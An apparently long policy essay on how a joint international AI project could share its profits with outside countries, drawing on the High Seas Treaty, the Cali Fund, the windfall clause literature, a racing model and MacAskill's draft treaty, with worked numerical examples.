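Companies may one day sell medicines made from organisms that live in the open ocean. The negotiators of the High Seas Treaty could not agree on what share of those sales to collect, so they began with a payment that does not depend on sales. Since 17 January 2026, each developed country in the treaty has owed a special fund a yearly payment equal to half its dues to the treaty's ordinary budget, according to UNSW's *BBNJ treaty enters into force* (2026). Those dues will follow the UN's scale of contributions, capped at 22 percent of the budget for any country. If the budget were 10 million dollars, a country whose dues were 10 percent would pay 1 million to the budget and another 500,000 to the fund.

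This fixed payment is easy to check, and it is due even if nobody ever sells a medicine. But it would stay at 500,000 dollars even if sales reached hundreds of billions. A joint AI project could use a fixed contribution like this to give outsiders something in the years before it had customers, but it would need another rule for sharing a windfall.

The parties can replace the fixed contribution with a percentage of sales, payments at stages of a product's development, or fees. If they cannot reach consensus, they need a three-quarters majority, so 27 of the treaty's 104 parties could block a change. allAfrica's *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* points out that Africa has only 22 votes, although its countries have much to gain from the decision. A party can delay the new terms for itself by up to four years.

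The developed countries currently owe money to a fund that does not yet exist. At their first meeting, in January 2027, the parties are due to appoint a 35-member committee to write the fund's founding document, which they would adopt at their second meeting. UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026) predicts that this will take at least another two years. A similar delay would be dangerous for an AI treaty. If non-members were due 10 percent of an annual profit of 3 trillion dollars and their fund opened two years late, the project would be holding 600 billion dollars of their money, and its members would have had time to find reasons to keep it.

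### The Cali Fund

Companies that develop drugs, cosmetics or seeds often use genetic sequences that scientists have put in free online databases. *Digital sequence information on genetic resources* (2024), the Convention on Biological Diversity decision that created the Cali Fund, asks larger companies to pay the fund 1 percent of their profits or 0.1 percent of their revenue, but payment is voluntary. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds, averaged over three years: 20 million dollars in assets, 50 million in sales and 5 million in profit. The list of industries includes AI services that work with genetic data, so a joint AI project that sold a model for drug design could be asked to pay.

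The charge applies to a company's whole profit or revenue because nobody can trace which sequence led to which product. Users download sequences from the main databases 34 million times a year, and only 16 percent of the sequences have a recorded country of origin, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026). The pharmaceutical industry objects that some medicines are developed without such data, so a charge on total revenue is disproportionate. An AI project would face the same dispute if outsiders claimed a share because their writing helped train its models. A flat percentage would be a crude but workable answer.

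The decision does not specify who chooses between profit and revenue. The two amounts are equal when profit is 10 percent of revenue, and a company with a higher margin pays less if it chooses revenue. Mediafax's *Un fond mondial trebuia să strângă un miliard de dolari* (2026) reported that Zero Carbon Analytics, a research group, found that the 15 largest drug companies earned about 161 billion dollars in profit in 2025 and could have paid the fund about 756 million. One percent of their profit would have been about 1.61 billion, so the group seems to have assumed that most of them would choose revenue.

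None of the 15 has paid. The UN Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Consolidated Annual Financial Report* (2026) lists only one contribution by the end of 2025, $1,000 from the British firm TierraViva AI. Four more small companies had paid by 10 November 2026, when the total reached $10,588. The fund's designers had hoped for $1 billion a year. Researchers at the London School of Economics estimated that the suggested rates could raise $3.65 billion a year if all 21,690 eligible companies paid, or $929 million after allowing for uneven participation and use of the data.

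The simplest explanation, given by Juliette Landry of the French think tank IDDRI in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*, is that a company may ask why it should contribute when its competitors do not. The decision invites governments to encourage payment, but Pakhi Das of the charity Plant-for-the-Planet knew of none that had passed or was discussing a law to do that. Companies also worry about paying twice. The fund certifies that each contributor has met its obligations for the year, but a national authority might refuse to recognise the certificate and demand its own payment.

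It is equally uncertain who will receive the money. The decision reserves at least half, where appropriate, for the needs of indigenous peoples and local communities. It also lists criteria for dividing the fund among countries, including the richness of their wildlife, the origin of the data and their need for support. Governments were supposed to turn these criteria into a formula at their conference in Armenia in October 2026. According to Miljö & Utveckling's *Cop17*, they confirmed the suggested rates but left most of the remaining rules for the next conference. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that that conference will take place in Ecuador in 2028.

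### A voluntary fund for AI

In February 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a 3 billion dollar fund to help developing countries build AI skills and computing capacity. Contributions would be voluntary, and the fund's size would not depend on how much AI companies earned. The fund would equal what the example treaty would give non-members in an ordinary year, and 0.1 percent of the example project's profit in a year when it made 3 trillion dollars.

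The Cali Fund's record suggests that companies will not give much voluntarily. Governments sometimes do, and the World Bank's IDA fund receives billions of dollars from them each year. IDA has decades of results, and its donors negotiate their pledges together, so each can see what the others are giving. Guterres's fund would probably raise more from a pledging round like IDA's than from appeals to individual companies. The fund could also start much sooner than a treaty, which would help countries that need computers and training now.

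### Revenue, profit or volume

The example project shows how much the base matters. In its ordinary year, revenue is 75 billion dollars, of which 30 billion is distributable profit. In the windfall year, revenue is 3,045 billion and costs are the same. In a poor year, revenue is 25 billion, which is less than the project's running costs of 30 billion.

| Billions of dollars | Poor year | Ordinary year | Windfall year |
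|---|---|---|---|
| 7 percent of revenue | 1.75 | 5.25 | 213 |
| 7 percent of distributable profit | 0 | 2.1 | 210 |
| 0.1 percent of revenue | 0.025 | 0.075 | 3 |
| 1 percent of distributable profit | 0 | 0.3 | 30 |

At equal rates, charging revenue instead of profit makes little difference in the windfall year, when nearly all revenue is profit, but a large difference in the other years. A 7 percent charge on revenue would take 17.5 percent of the ordinary year's profit and deepen the poor year's loss. Members would therefore accept a much higher rate on profit than on revenue. The Cali Fund's rate on profit is ten times its rate on revenue. At those rates, outsiders would receive much less from a charge on revenue in both the ordinary and the windfall year.

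Outsiders may still prefer a share of revenue because revenue is easier to check than profit. An auditor can compare the project's bank receipts with its invoices and with the usage records that its computers produce automatically. Each payment also appears in the accounts of a customer, who has no reason to understate it. To check profit, the auditor must also judge every cost, including the rent on the data centres, how fast the chips lose value and the size of the reserves.

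Suppose state-owned companies in A, B and C supply the project's electricity and data centres, and raise their bills by 10, 6 and 4 billion dollars. Distributable profit falls from 30 to 10 billion, and a 7 percent charge on it falls from 2.1 billion to 700 million. The members recover the lost 20 billion through their own companies, so together they gain the 1.4 billion that outsiders lose. B and C would have protested if only A's company had raised its bills, but no member has a reason to object when the increases match the investment shares. The outsiders would need their own auditor, with the right to reject inflated costs. A charge on revenue would have stayed at 5.25 billion despite the higher bills.

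The project could still hide revenue. If it sold all its access to national licensees at half the market price, its revenue would fall to 37.5 billion and the charge would halve, while the licensees would make the profit the project gave up. Free access for the members' ministries would not count as revenue. The treaty could address both problems by applying the charge to the first sale to an independent customer and valuing free use at the market price.

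Payments for oil or ore are easiest to check when they are based on volume, because an inspector can measure barrels or tonnes. AI has no equally stable unit. A charge of 7 cents on a unit of computing that sells for a dollar is modest, but if the price fell to 10 cents, the same charge would take 70 percent of it. Payment in kind, which Article 82 allows, avoids this problem. Outside countries could receive 7 percent of the project's computing output, whatever it was worth. They would need reliable electricity and internet access to use it, or the right to resell it if they lacked either.

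Combining two bases would protect both sides better than any single base. The treaty could require the project to pay 7 percent of its profit or 1 percent of its revenue, whichever was larger. The project would then owe 250 million dollars in the poor year, 2.1 billion in the ordinary year and 210 billion in the windfall year. If the members inflated costs until the ordinary year's profit disappeared, the project would still owe 750 million.

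## The windfall clause

The Cali Fund relies on contributions from money companies already earn, and very few have paid. Under a windfall clause, a company instead promises part of a profit so large that it will probably never earn it. Bostrom suggested the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues worked it out in detail at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). They count nations and universities as "firms", but they wrote the proposal with private companies in mind, so a joint AI project would have to change parts of it.

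### How the promise works

A company that signs before anyone knows who will build the most profitable AI gives up only a small chance of a very large sum, so the expected cost of signing is low. That cost is much higher once the company has a clear lead, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to sign soon.

The amount the company owes depends on its yearly profit before income tax, as a percentage of gross world product. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest 1 percent as a rough threshold for a windfall. A shorter paper with the same title, *The Windfall Clause* (2019), defines a windfall as profit that a firm could not earn without fundamental breakthroughs in AI. A percentage threshold is easier to enforce because nobody has to prove what caused the profit.

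The rates rise by bracket, as in an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustration. The dollar amounts assume a gross world product of $120 trillion, roughly its level in 2026.

| Profit as a percentage of gross world product | Profit in dollars | Rate on profit in this bracket |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | Up to 120 billion | 0 |
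| 0.1 to 1 | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion | 1 percent |
| 1 to 10 | 1.2 trillion to 12 trillion | 20 percent |
| Above 10 | Above 12 trillion | 50 percent |

In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to reach the second bracket, and O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that would have reached the third. The 1 percent rate is close to what large American companies already give to charity. Its main purpose is to get the company used to paying while the sums are small. Early payments would also make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant the promise to be binding.

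The money goes to a separate body, which signs the contract with the company. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three versions of this body. The first employs experts in fields such as public health and economics to make grants to the projects that do the most good per dollar. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third funds teams that apply AI to the United Nations' development goals, and its board might include governments, AI companies and elected representatives.

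### What the example project would owe

The payment for a year is:

0.01 × (profit in the second bracket) + 0.2 × (profit in the third) + 0.5 × (profit in the fourth)

The example project's ordinary profit of 30 billion dollars is 0.025 percent of gross world product, so the project would owe nothing unless its profit quadrupled.

A profit of 3 trillion dollars is 2.5 percent of gross world product. The project would owe nothing on the first 120 billion, 10.8 billion on the next 1,080 billion, and 360 billion on the remaining 1,800 billion. The total is 370.8 billion dollars, or 12.4 percent of its profit. If 6 billion people live outside the member countries, that is about 62 dollars per person.

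The example treaty described earlier gives non-members the first 10 percent of profit and everything above the members' return cap. A windfall clause at these rates therefore favors the members much more than the treaty does. Non-members would receive more from the clause than from a flat 10 percent share only if profits passed about 2.3 trillion dollars a year.

Linking the brackets to gross world product keeps an ordinary profit from counting as a windfall after decades of growth. But AI might cause that growth. If gross world product doubled to 240 trillion dollars and the project still earned 3 trillion, its payment would fall from 371 billion to 142 billion. That would be reasonable if the growth had made everyone richer, but if most of it were in the member countries, outsiders would receive less while falling further behind.

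### Why company directors may sign

Directors must act in the interests of their company, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that they can still legally promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars, at least in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware courts let directors make charitable gifts of a reasonable size, and they treat the limit on tax-deductible gifts, 10 percent of a company's taxable income, as a guide to what is reasonable. A payment of 12.4 percent would exceed that limit. But courts generally judge a business decision by what the directors knew when they made it, so the relevant cost is the one expected at signing.

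O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1 percent chance of earning 5 trillion dollars a year from 2060 onwards, in a world economy of 268 trillion. If it did, it would owe 488 billion a year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, those payments are worth about 65 billion dollars in 2019, so a 1 percent chance of owing them costs about 650 million. That is only 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. In return, the company might gain customers' goodwill, recruit researchers more easily and face less risk that a government would seize its assets.

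Stock options work in a similar way. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in more than $5.3 billion. The whole company had been valued at about $100 million earlier that year, so nobody could have called the options excessive when the company issued them. O'Keefe and colleagues add that shareholders would normally have only three years after the signing to challenge a windfall clause, and that courts are reluctant to cancel a contract that innocent outsiders rely on.

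The argument is much weaker for a company that is close to a windfall. If the company had a 10 percent chance of starting to owe the same payments in five years, the expected cost would be about 290 billion dollars. Few boards could defend giving away that much for goodwill. A leading AI company could therefore have signed much more safely in 2020 than in 2026.

### When states make the promise

A joint AI project would have no private shareholders to sue its directors. The member states would write the clause into the founding treaty, and international law would then oblige them to honour it, however expensive it became. They would not have to show that the payments benefited the project.

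The members could, however, agree among themselves to amend the treaty. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties offers outside states some protection. If a treaty's parties give an outside state a right and intend it to be permanent, they cannot later remove it without that state's consent. The founding treaty should therefore specify that the right to the payments is irrevocable and grant it to named states or groups of states, because a promise to "humanity" would leave nobody with a clear right to object.

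The joint project would also be taxed differently from a company. O'Keefe and colleagues set the 20 percent rate slightly below a typical corporate tax rate, so that the clause would act as a second layer of tax. An American company with a taxable profit of 3 trillion dollars could owe about 630 billion in federal tax as well as 371 billion under the clause. International organisations usually pay no income tax, so the joint project would owe only the 371 billion. Outsiders could reasonably ask for a higher rate, and 40 percent in the third bracket would give them 731 billion.

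The tax exemption also removes a technical problem. Larks (2023) pointed out in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, that the clause applies to profit before tax. If governments raised taxes sharply after a windfall, the tax and the clause together could exceed the total profit.

Finally, the members would bear the cost through their dividends, and the amount depends on where the treaty applies the brackets.

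| Windfall year, billions of dollars | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend before the clause | 1,500 | 900 | 600 | 3,000 |
| Cost if the brackets apply to the project's profit | 185.4 | 111.2 | 74.2 | 370.8 |
| Cost if they apply to each member's dividend | 70.8 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 83.4 |

Applying the brackets to each member separately would cut the total payment by more than three-quarters, because B and C would stay in the 1 percent bracket. A would also pay 85 percent of the total while owning half of the project. The treaty should therefore base the payment on the project's whole profit, before the members divide it.

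### A model of when rivals would sign

A joint project might compete with private companies or with another group of states, and might refuse to sign a windfall clause unless its competitors signed too. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this problem by adding a windfall clause to the racing model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, firms can move faster by cutting safety, and enmity measures how much a firm minds a rival's victory.

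Bova and colleagues add two numbers. The pledge, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner gives away. Donation enmity, written here as w, measures how much firms dislike the causes that receive the money. It is 0 if giving the money to those causes is as good as winning it, and 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If the winner's AI is safe, the payoffs are:

- Winner: 1 − τw
- Each loser: (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − w)

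The difference between the payoffs from winning and losing is (1 − τ)e, so a larger pledge makes winning less important. If firms pledge everything (τ = 1), winning is no better than losing and no firm has a reason to cut safety. Every firm then chooses full safety and receives 1 − w. A firm will sign if this payoff is at least as large as the one it expects from racing without the clause.

The table applies the model's equations to three races in which the firms do not know who is ahead when they sign but find out before they choose their level of safety. The first race is the paper's main example. The last column assumes a full pledge and a donation enmity of 0.4.

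| Race | Chance of disaster without a clause | Expected payoff without a clause | Firms sign a full pledge if w is at most | Chance that the leader later prefers no clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 firms, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 72% |
| 3 firms, μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 53% | 0.31 | 0.69 | 34% |
| 3 firms, μ = 1, e = 1 | 75% | 0.08 | 0.92 | 6% |

Firms are more willing to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous, because they have less to lose by giving up the prize. In the most dangerous race, they would sign even if they thought the donations were almost as bad as a disaster.

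Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw after learning who is ahead. The last column supports this for very dangerous races but not for less dangerous ones. A leader far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win, so it gains nothing from the clause and would rather keep what the clause makes it give away. In the first race, the lead is that large 56 percent of the time. The losers want to keep the clause in all three races.

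A leader with a narrower advantage would keep the clause but ask for a smaller pledge. Suppose it would choose a safety level of 0.5 without a clause and has a donation enmity of 0.4. A pledge of 62.5 percent is enough to make full safety its best choice. Its expected payoff would then be 0.75, compared with 0.6 under a full pledge and 0.5 with no clause. Parties to an AI treaty should therefore expect pressure to renegotiate even from a leader that benefits from the clause.

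The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would do little to slow a race. The example project would give away 12.4 percent of its windfall, and with a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of that size would lower the chance of disaster in the middle race only from 53 to 50 percent. They designed their rates to share wealth, and only much higher rates would make winning unimportant.

The model also makes several generous assumptions. It assumes that there is only one winner, that a disaster destroys all the value for everyone, and that no firm can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. It also assumes that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the firms trust the winner to pay. Bova and colleagues leave races with several winners or with competitors other than firms to later research. Governments may well differ from firms in their donation enmity. A state would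 be much less willing to sign if it regarded payments to a rival's citizens as nearly as bad as a disaster.

### Profits that move or disappear

A company that owes 371 billion dollars has a strong reason to report a smaller profit, and it could do so by assigning its earnings to a subsidiary that never signed the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues would prevent this by binding the whole corporate group and adding up the profits of all its parts, wherever they arise. The company also could not pay everything out to shareholders first, because a binding clause creates a debt, and the law lets a company pay dividends only from what remains after its debts.

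A company might also try to avoid the clause by selling the AI to a company outside the agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the sale price would itself count as profit. Suppose the AI is worth 9 trillion dollars, of which two-thirds would go to the clause and one-third to the shareholders. If the company sold it for 6 trillion, the clause would apply to that amount, and the shareholders would be worse off than if the company had kept the AI. This argument holds if the sale price is close to the AI's true value, but not if the company sells cheaply to a friendly buyer and its owners benefit in some other way.

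Spreading income over several years is an easier way to reduce the amount owed, because the brackets apply to each year separately. If the example project earned 3 trillion dollars in one year and nothing in the next two, it would owe 371 billion. If it spread the same income evenly over three years, it would owe 8.8 billion a year, or 26.4 billion altogether. The project could do this by letting customers pay in instalments. To counter this, the treaty could require the project to count the whole value of a contract in the year the customer signs it.

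Members can also take their gains as services. Suppose the project gives the members' ministries and armed forces 1.8 trillion dollars' worth of free AI. Its profit falls from 3 trillion dollars to 1.2 trillion, which is exactly 1 percent of gross world product, and its payment falls from 371 billion dollars to 10.8 billion. As with a charge on revenue, the treaty could prevent this by valuing free use at the market price. Lower prices for every customer are less of a problem, since people in other countries benefit too.

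O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payment on a company's stock-market value, which managers cannot easily push down without angering shareholders. Under this approach, a company might have to pay in a year when it made no profit. A joint project owned by states would probably have no stock-market value.

Accounting rules cannot assign a monetary value to power. If the members used the AI to gain a decisive military advantage, a share of the profits could not make up for what outsiders lost. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that their clause distributes the income from advanced AI but does not change who controls it. Outside countries that cared about control would have to negotiate for it separately.

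### Enforcing the promise

A company that owed large payments under the clause would by then be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that it could exhaust its opponents in court, or bribe and threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing a country with reliable courts, making the company pay the recipients' legal costs, giving the recipients an ownership stake, and letting them use the company's AI in any lawsuit.

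Ordinary contract law might be too weak to enforce the clause even if the courts were honest. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English law by a law student, considers a developer that breaks the agreement shortly before its windfall. A court would normally base damages on the chance that the money would have come. If the judge regarded a windfall as "remote speculation", the damages could be close to nothing. The recipients would need technical evidence to show that the windfall was likely, and the developer would hold most of that evidence.

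They could instead ask the court to order the developer to carry out its promise. English courts will not make this order if the promise was purely a gift, or if the order would force the developer to break a contract with an innocent third party. A developer could therefore put its technology beyond the court's reach by selling it early to an honest buyer.

This could make breaking the promise profitable. If the example project had a 30 percent chance of losing in court, refusing to pay 371 billion dollars would cost it 111 billion on average, plus legal fees. The student recommends that the recipients give something in return for the promise, that a panel of experts chosen in advance decide any damages, and that the developer pay in a special class of shares, because courts are more willing to order the transfer of something unique. None of these is foolproof. For example, the developer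 would want AI sceptics on the panel. The student stopped working on the research in 2023 and recommended getting an experienced barrister's opinion, so the analysis is more a warning than a settled account of the law.

A joint project of states would be even harder to sue. National courts usually give international organisations immunity, and an international court can hear a case only if the states involved have accepted its authority. The members could make their promise to pay outsiders more credible by giving up some control of the money in advance. Customers could pay into an account at a bank outside the member countries, and the bank would deduct the amount due to outsiders before sending on the rest. The members could still tell customers to pay elsewhere, but the breach of the treaty would be immediately obvious. Intelsat's quarrel with its supervisory body over a much smaller payment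 suggests that a written formula alone would not be enough.

### Rivals that do not sign

Investors may prefer a company that has made no promise to give away its profits. If the more public-spirited companies sign and then struggle to raise money, the clause could help companies that didn't sign to win. O'Keefe and colleagues say the project may not be worth pursuing if nobody can solve this problem.

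Proponents of the clause argue that windfall profits are so improbable that they make up very little of a company's present value, so giving some away should not change its incentives much. But a small chance of an enormous sum can be worth a great deal. Suppose the example project has a 1 percent chance of earning 3 trillion dollars a year, a 30 percent chance of earning 30 billion, and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected profit is 39 billion a year, and 30 billion of that comes from the windfall. The clause would reduce the expected profit by 3.7 billion, or almost 10 percent, enough to matter to an investor choosing between two similar companies.

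O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest that the company could pay the recipients in shares and sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the windfall. That would help it raise money, but it would also create a loophole. If the company kept selling exempt shares until they made up 90 percent of the total, the clause would cover only a tenth of its profit.

A joint project would depend less on private investors because its members pay from their national budgets. It would still have to compete for that money, since B could put its 30 billion dollars into a national AI company that owed outsiders nothing. Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only when every competitor has signed. This protects those that sign early, but it lets any single rival block the payments to outsiders by refusing to sign. A compromise would apply a low rate from the start and raise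 it as named rivals join.

### Who spends the money

Larks argues that the clause could make racing worse by giving too much power to the winner's chief executive. An executive may normally own a few percent of a company's profits, but could control perhaps half of the donations if management decided how to spend them. Rivals with different politics would then have even more reason to win. They would also lose the gains on their own shares in the winning company, which would otherwise have made losing the race easier to accept.

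The designs that O'Keefe and colleagues sketch would give the money to an independent body. When readers pointed this out, Larks replied that no company known to have signed a windfall clause had set up a legally binding trust, and that management would probably have great influence over one. Larks thought supervision by the board of directors would not help much, because boards at technology start-ups are often weak. Larks would prefer to fix the recipients in advance. If every competitor chose the same ones, each would care less about who won.

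In a joint project, the danger would come from the largest member. A would pay 185 billion dollars into the fund, and if votes followed investment shares, it would need only one ally to direct all 371 billion, including the half from B and C. It could then use the money promised to outsiders for its own foreign policy, rewarding friendly governments and ignoring the rest.

A fixed formula, such as an equal payment to every person, would leave much less to control. But O'Keefe and colleagues have reservations about relying on cash alone, citing the charity evaluator GiveWell's finding that some health programmes, such as malaria prevention, do more good per dollar than cash grants. Cash payments also do little for public goods, which no individual has enough reason to buy. Their design for an expert fund therefore includes safeguards. Managers could not approve grants that mainly benefited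 their own country, each country could receive only a limited amount, and an independent organisation could sue managers who misused the money. These rules would suit an AI treaty well, though the members might resist the right to sue.

### The Windfall Trust and later proposals

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, took up the idea of a trust that would belong to all of humanity. Its *The Windfall Trust* describes the plan. AI companies would pay into the trust under windfall clauses, and the trust would invest the money and pay people an income, starting with the poorest. Foresight Institute's *Windfall Trust* lists legal forms that the planners considered, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and an Islamic charitable endowment. They wanted a structure that could pay a basic income worldwide even if no company ever earned a windfall.

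In late 2024 the institute was turning the project into a separate organisation. The Windfall Trust has since focused more on advising governments. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* calls it a "policy accelerator", and IACC's *Adrian Brown* lists its main concerns as job losses, concentrated wealth and shrinking tax revenue. It has published a collection of possible policies, described in its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, and wants to help individual countries prepare their own plans. The change is sensible, since governments can tax companies that would never volunteer to share their gains. But a national plan mainly helps a country's own residents, whereas the original trust would have paid people everywhere.

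O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a voluntary clause to a tax partly because tax revenue would go mostly to the rich countries where AI companies are based, and they doubted those countries would agree to share it globally. They said a fair and well-designed global tax should replace the clause if governments ever adopted one.

By 2026 most new proposals involved shares in AI companies. In April OpenAI suggested a public wealth fund that would own such shares and pay dividends to citizens (The Tech Portal, *OpenAI proposes AI driven economic change including robot taxes, public wealth funds*, 2026). Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy paid in shares. Zuckerman also suspects that AI companies that favour public ownership may want insurance against regulation and competition. O'Keefe and colleagues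 had offered protection from hostile governments as a selling point of their clause, so a promise made for selfish reasons could still have value. The selfish motive would be a reason to make the promise binding before the political pressure faded.

Shares pay the public sooner than a windfall clause does, because they can pay dividends long before a company's profits reach 1 percent of gross world product. Shares also cost the company more at the start. O'Keefe and colleagues recognised this trade-off in 2020 and thought companies would find a distant obligation easier to accept.

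OpenAI Foundation's *Economic Futures in the Age of AI* lists windfall mechanisms among the ideas worth studying and testing in pilots. Nobody can test the 20 percent bracket until a company earns more than a trillion dollars a year, but a joint project could test everything else. If the example treaty applied the 1 percent rate from the first dollar of profit, the project would pay $300 million in an ordinary year. That would be enough to set up the fund, choose its managers and find where the rules fail while the members still had little reason to cheat.

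## Published plans for a joint AI project

Several researchers have published plans for a joint AI project, but they give much more detail about who should control it than about who should receive the money. Of the six plans compared here, only William MacAskill's gives percentages for dividing the whole profit. MacAskill, a philosopher, published it through Forethought in January 2026 as a draft treaty in plain English, and warned that the specifics were almost certainly wrong.

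### Fixed percentages in MacAskill's treaty

The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity. Eight other founders would share 15 percent. Four of them (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) already exchange intelligence with the United States, and the other four (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea) are essential to making advanced chips. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy another 23 percent in stages. The last 10 percent would be reserved for countries "in good standing", which would receive it without investing. Profits would be divided in proportion to equity, with no cap and no rising scale.

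| Billions of dollars a year | Share of equity | 30 billion profit | 3 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 15.6 | 1,560 |
| Eight other founders | 15% | 4.5 | 450 |
| Buyers of shares sold in stages | 23% | 6.9 | 690 |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | 3 | 300 |

In the largest outcome, the American share comes to about 4,600 dollars for each American.

The founders invest in proportion to their equity. If the project needed 100 billion dollars and everyone who bought shares paid the same price, the United States would put in about 58 billion, the other founders 17 billion and the later buyers 26 billion. Investors would bear the whole loss if the project failed. In the ordinary year, a profit of 30 billion would earn them 27 percent on their money instead of 30, because a tenth of the profit goes to the reserve. If the project cost the trillion dollars that Forethought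 forecasts for the largest training run, the same profit would earn them only 2.7 percent, less than many government bonds pay.

Half of the reserve goes to countries in equal amounts and half in proportion to population. Suppose all 193 members of the United Nations are in good standing and have a combined population of 8 billion. Each country would receive 777 million dollars plus 18.75 dollars per inhabitant in the largest outcome, and 7.8 million dollars plus 19 cents per inhabitant in the ordinary year.

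| Population of the country | Payment from 30 billion profit | Payment from 3 trillion profit | Per person, from 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.8 million | 777 million | 77,700 dollars |
| 10 million | 9.6 million | 965 million | 96 dollars |
| 100 million | 27 million | 2.7 billion | 27 dollars |
| 1.4 billion | 270 million | 27 billion | 19 dollars |

The half divided equally among countries avoids a weakness of the formulas proposed for seabed royalties, which could give a tiny island state only a few thousand dollars. But it overcorrects, since the smallest states would become very rich while India would receive 19 dollars per person. Neither half depends on income, so Switzerland would get about five times as much per person as Nigeria because it has fewer people. The equal half would also make statehood worth 777 million dollars a year, so the treaty would need a firm definition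 of a country.

Members seem to qualify for the reserve too, because the draft gives them everything non-members in good standing receive, and more. If so, the United States would receive another 7 billion dollars from the reserve in the largest outcome. Excluding the nine founders from the reserve would raise every other country's payments by roughly 5 to 10 percent.

### Losing good standing

A country loses its good standing if it trains an AI model with more than 10^27 calculations without the project's permission, or if it attacks a member, including by cyber attack. It then loses its share of the profit, its access to the project's models and all AI-related trade.

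The lost money alone would not deter a serious rival. In the largest outcome, China would forfeit about 27 billion dollars a year, which is 0.9 percent of the profit. In the two-country racing model described earlier, a follower had to receive about 45 percent before the dangerous range disappeared. The loss of trade would hurt China far more than the loss of money. Most other countries could not afford such a training run, so the reserve would pay them to forgo one they were not going to attempt. The payments may still be worthwhile if they make these countries willing to enforce the trade ban against a country that breaks the rules.

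China could earn much more by joining. The draft invites China to buy some of the 23 percent. It also leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, partly to make Chinese membership more likely. A 10 percent stake would pay $300 billion in the largest outcome, as much as the entire reserve.

Members decide by a two-thirds vote, weighted by equity, whether a country is in good standing. The nine founders together hold 67 percent of the votes, just enough to expel a country from the reserve without the votes of the other countries that depend on it. Treaty amendments need the same majority, so the founders could also abolish the reserve. The draft does not specify who would receive an expelled country's money. If it went to the remaining countries, including the founders, they would profit a little from each expulsion.

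Forethought's summary of the plan includes a further safeguard, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but the treaty text leaves it out. Without it, the United States could gain enough votes to amend the treaty alone, because shares owned by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would own 52 of the remaining 77 points and so have 67.5 percent of the votes, unless the treaty fixed the American vote at 52 percent.

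The United States could decide how the project's money is used. The draft lists the decisions that need a two-thirds majority, such as releasing a model or choosing the company that builds it. Prices, financial reserves and the size of the dividend are not on the list, so a simple majority would decide them, and the United States would have one. It could vote every year to spend the whole profit on the next training run, and other countries would receive none of it.

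MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. His defence is that the United States already dominates AI and would probably develop AGI without foreign partners if the terms were less favourable. This is a good argument for letting the United States run the project, but not for leaving it free to withhold the dividend. A treaty could leave the United States in day-to-day control and still require the project to pay out a fixed part of its profit.

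The other founders would have some ways to resist. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, every data centre would have a kill switch that all the founders' leaders could use, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. Countries that rely on the reserve would have none of these.

The draft has two further gaps that could involve more money than the reserve. The project would hire one or more AI companies to develop the AI, and its members could vote to give those companies the right to sell the results. The draft sets no price for that right, so most of the profit could end up with a contractor. The draft also promises countries in good standing "a fair share of newly-valuable resources" without defining the resources or the share.

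### Sharing without a formula

The Centre for Future Generations' "CERN for AI" would cost 30 to 35 billion euros over its first three years, most of it for data centres. In *CERN for AI*, Juijn, Pataki and colleagues suggest a system of shares that benefits smaller countries but still encourages larger ones to invest more. They give no formula, and the two aims conflict. The example project could, for example, pay half of its dividends to A, B and C equally and half in proportion to their investment.

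| Billions of dollars a year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion profit, by investment only | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 30 billion profit, half equal | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8 |
| 3 trillion profit, by investment only | 1,500 | 900 | 600 |
| 3 trillion profit, half equal | 1,250 | 950 | 800 |

C gains a third, but each dollar of capital now earns 15 cents on top of the equal payment in the ordinary year, instead of 30. A would have less reason to invest each additional billion. Small countries could instead receive a fixed minimum, which would cost large investors less when profits were high.

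Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, describe dividends from the sale of AI models, but also propose spending the revenue on more research or lower taxes. If all the money went into tax cuts, the ordinary year's profit would be worth about 67 dollars to each of the EU's 450 million residents, and the largest profit about 6,700 dollars. If it all went into research, the ordinary profit would pay for most of another three-year budget, while the largest would be far more than the institution could spend.

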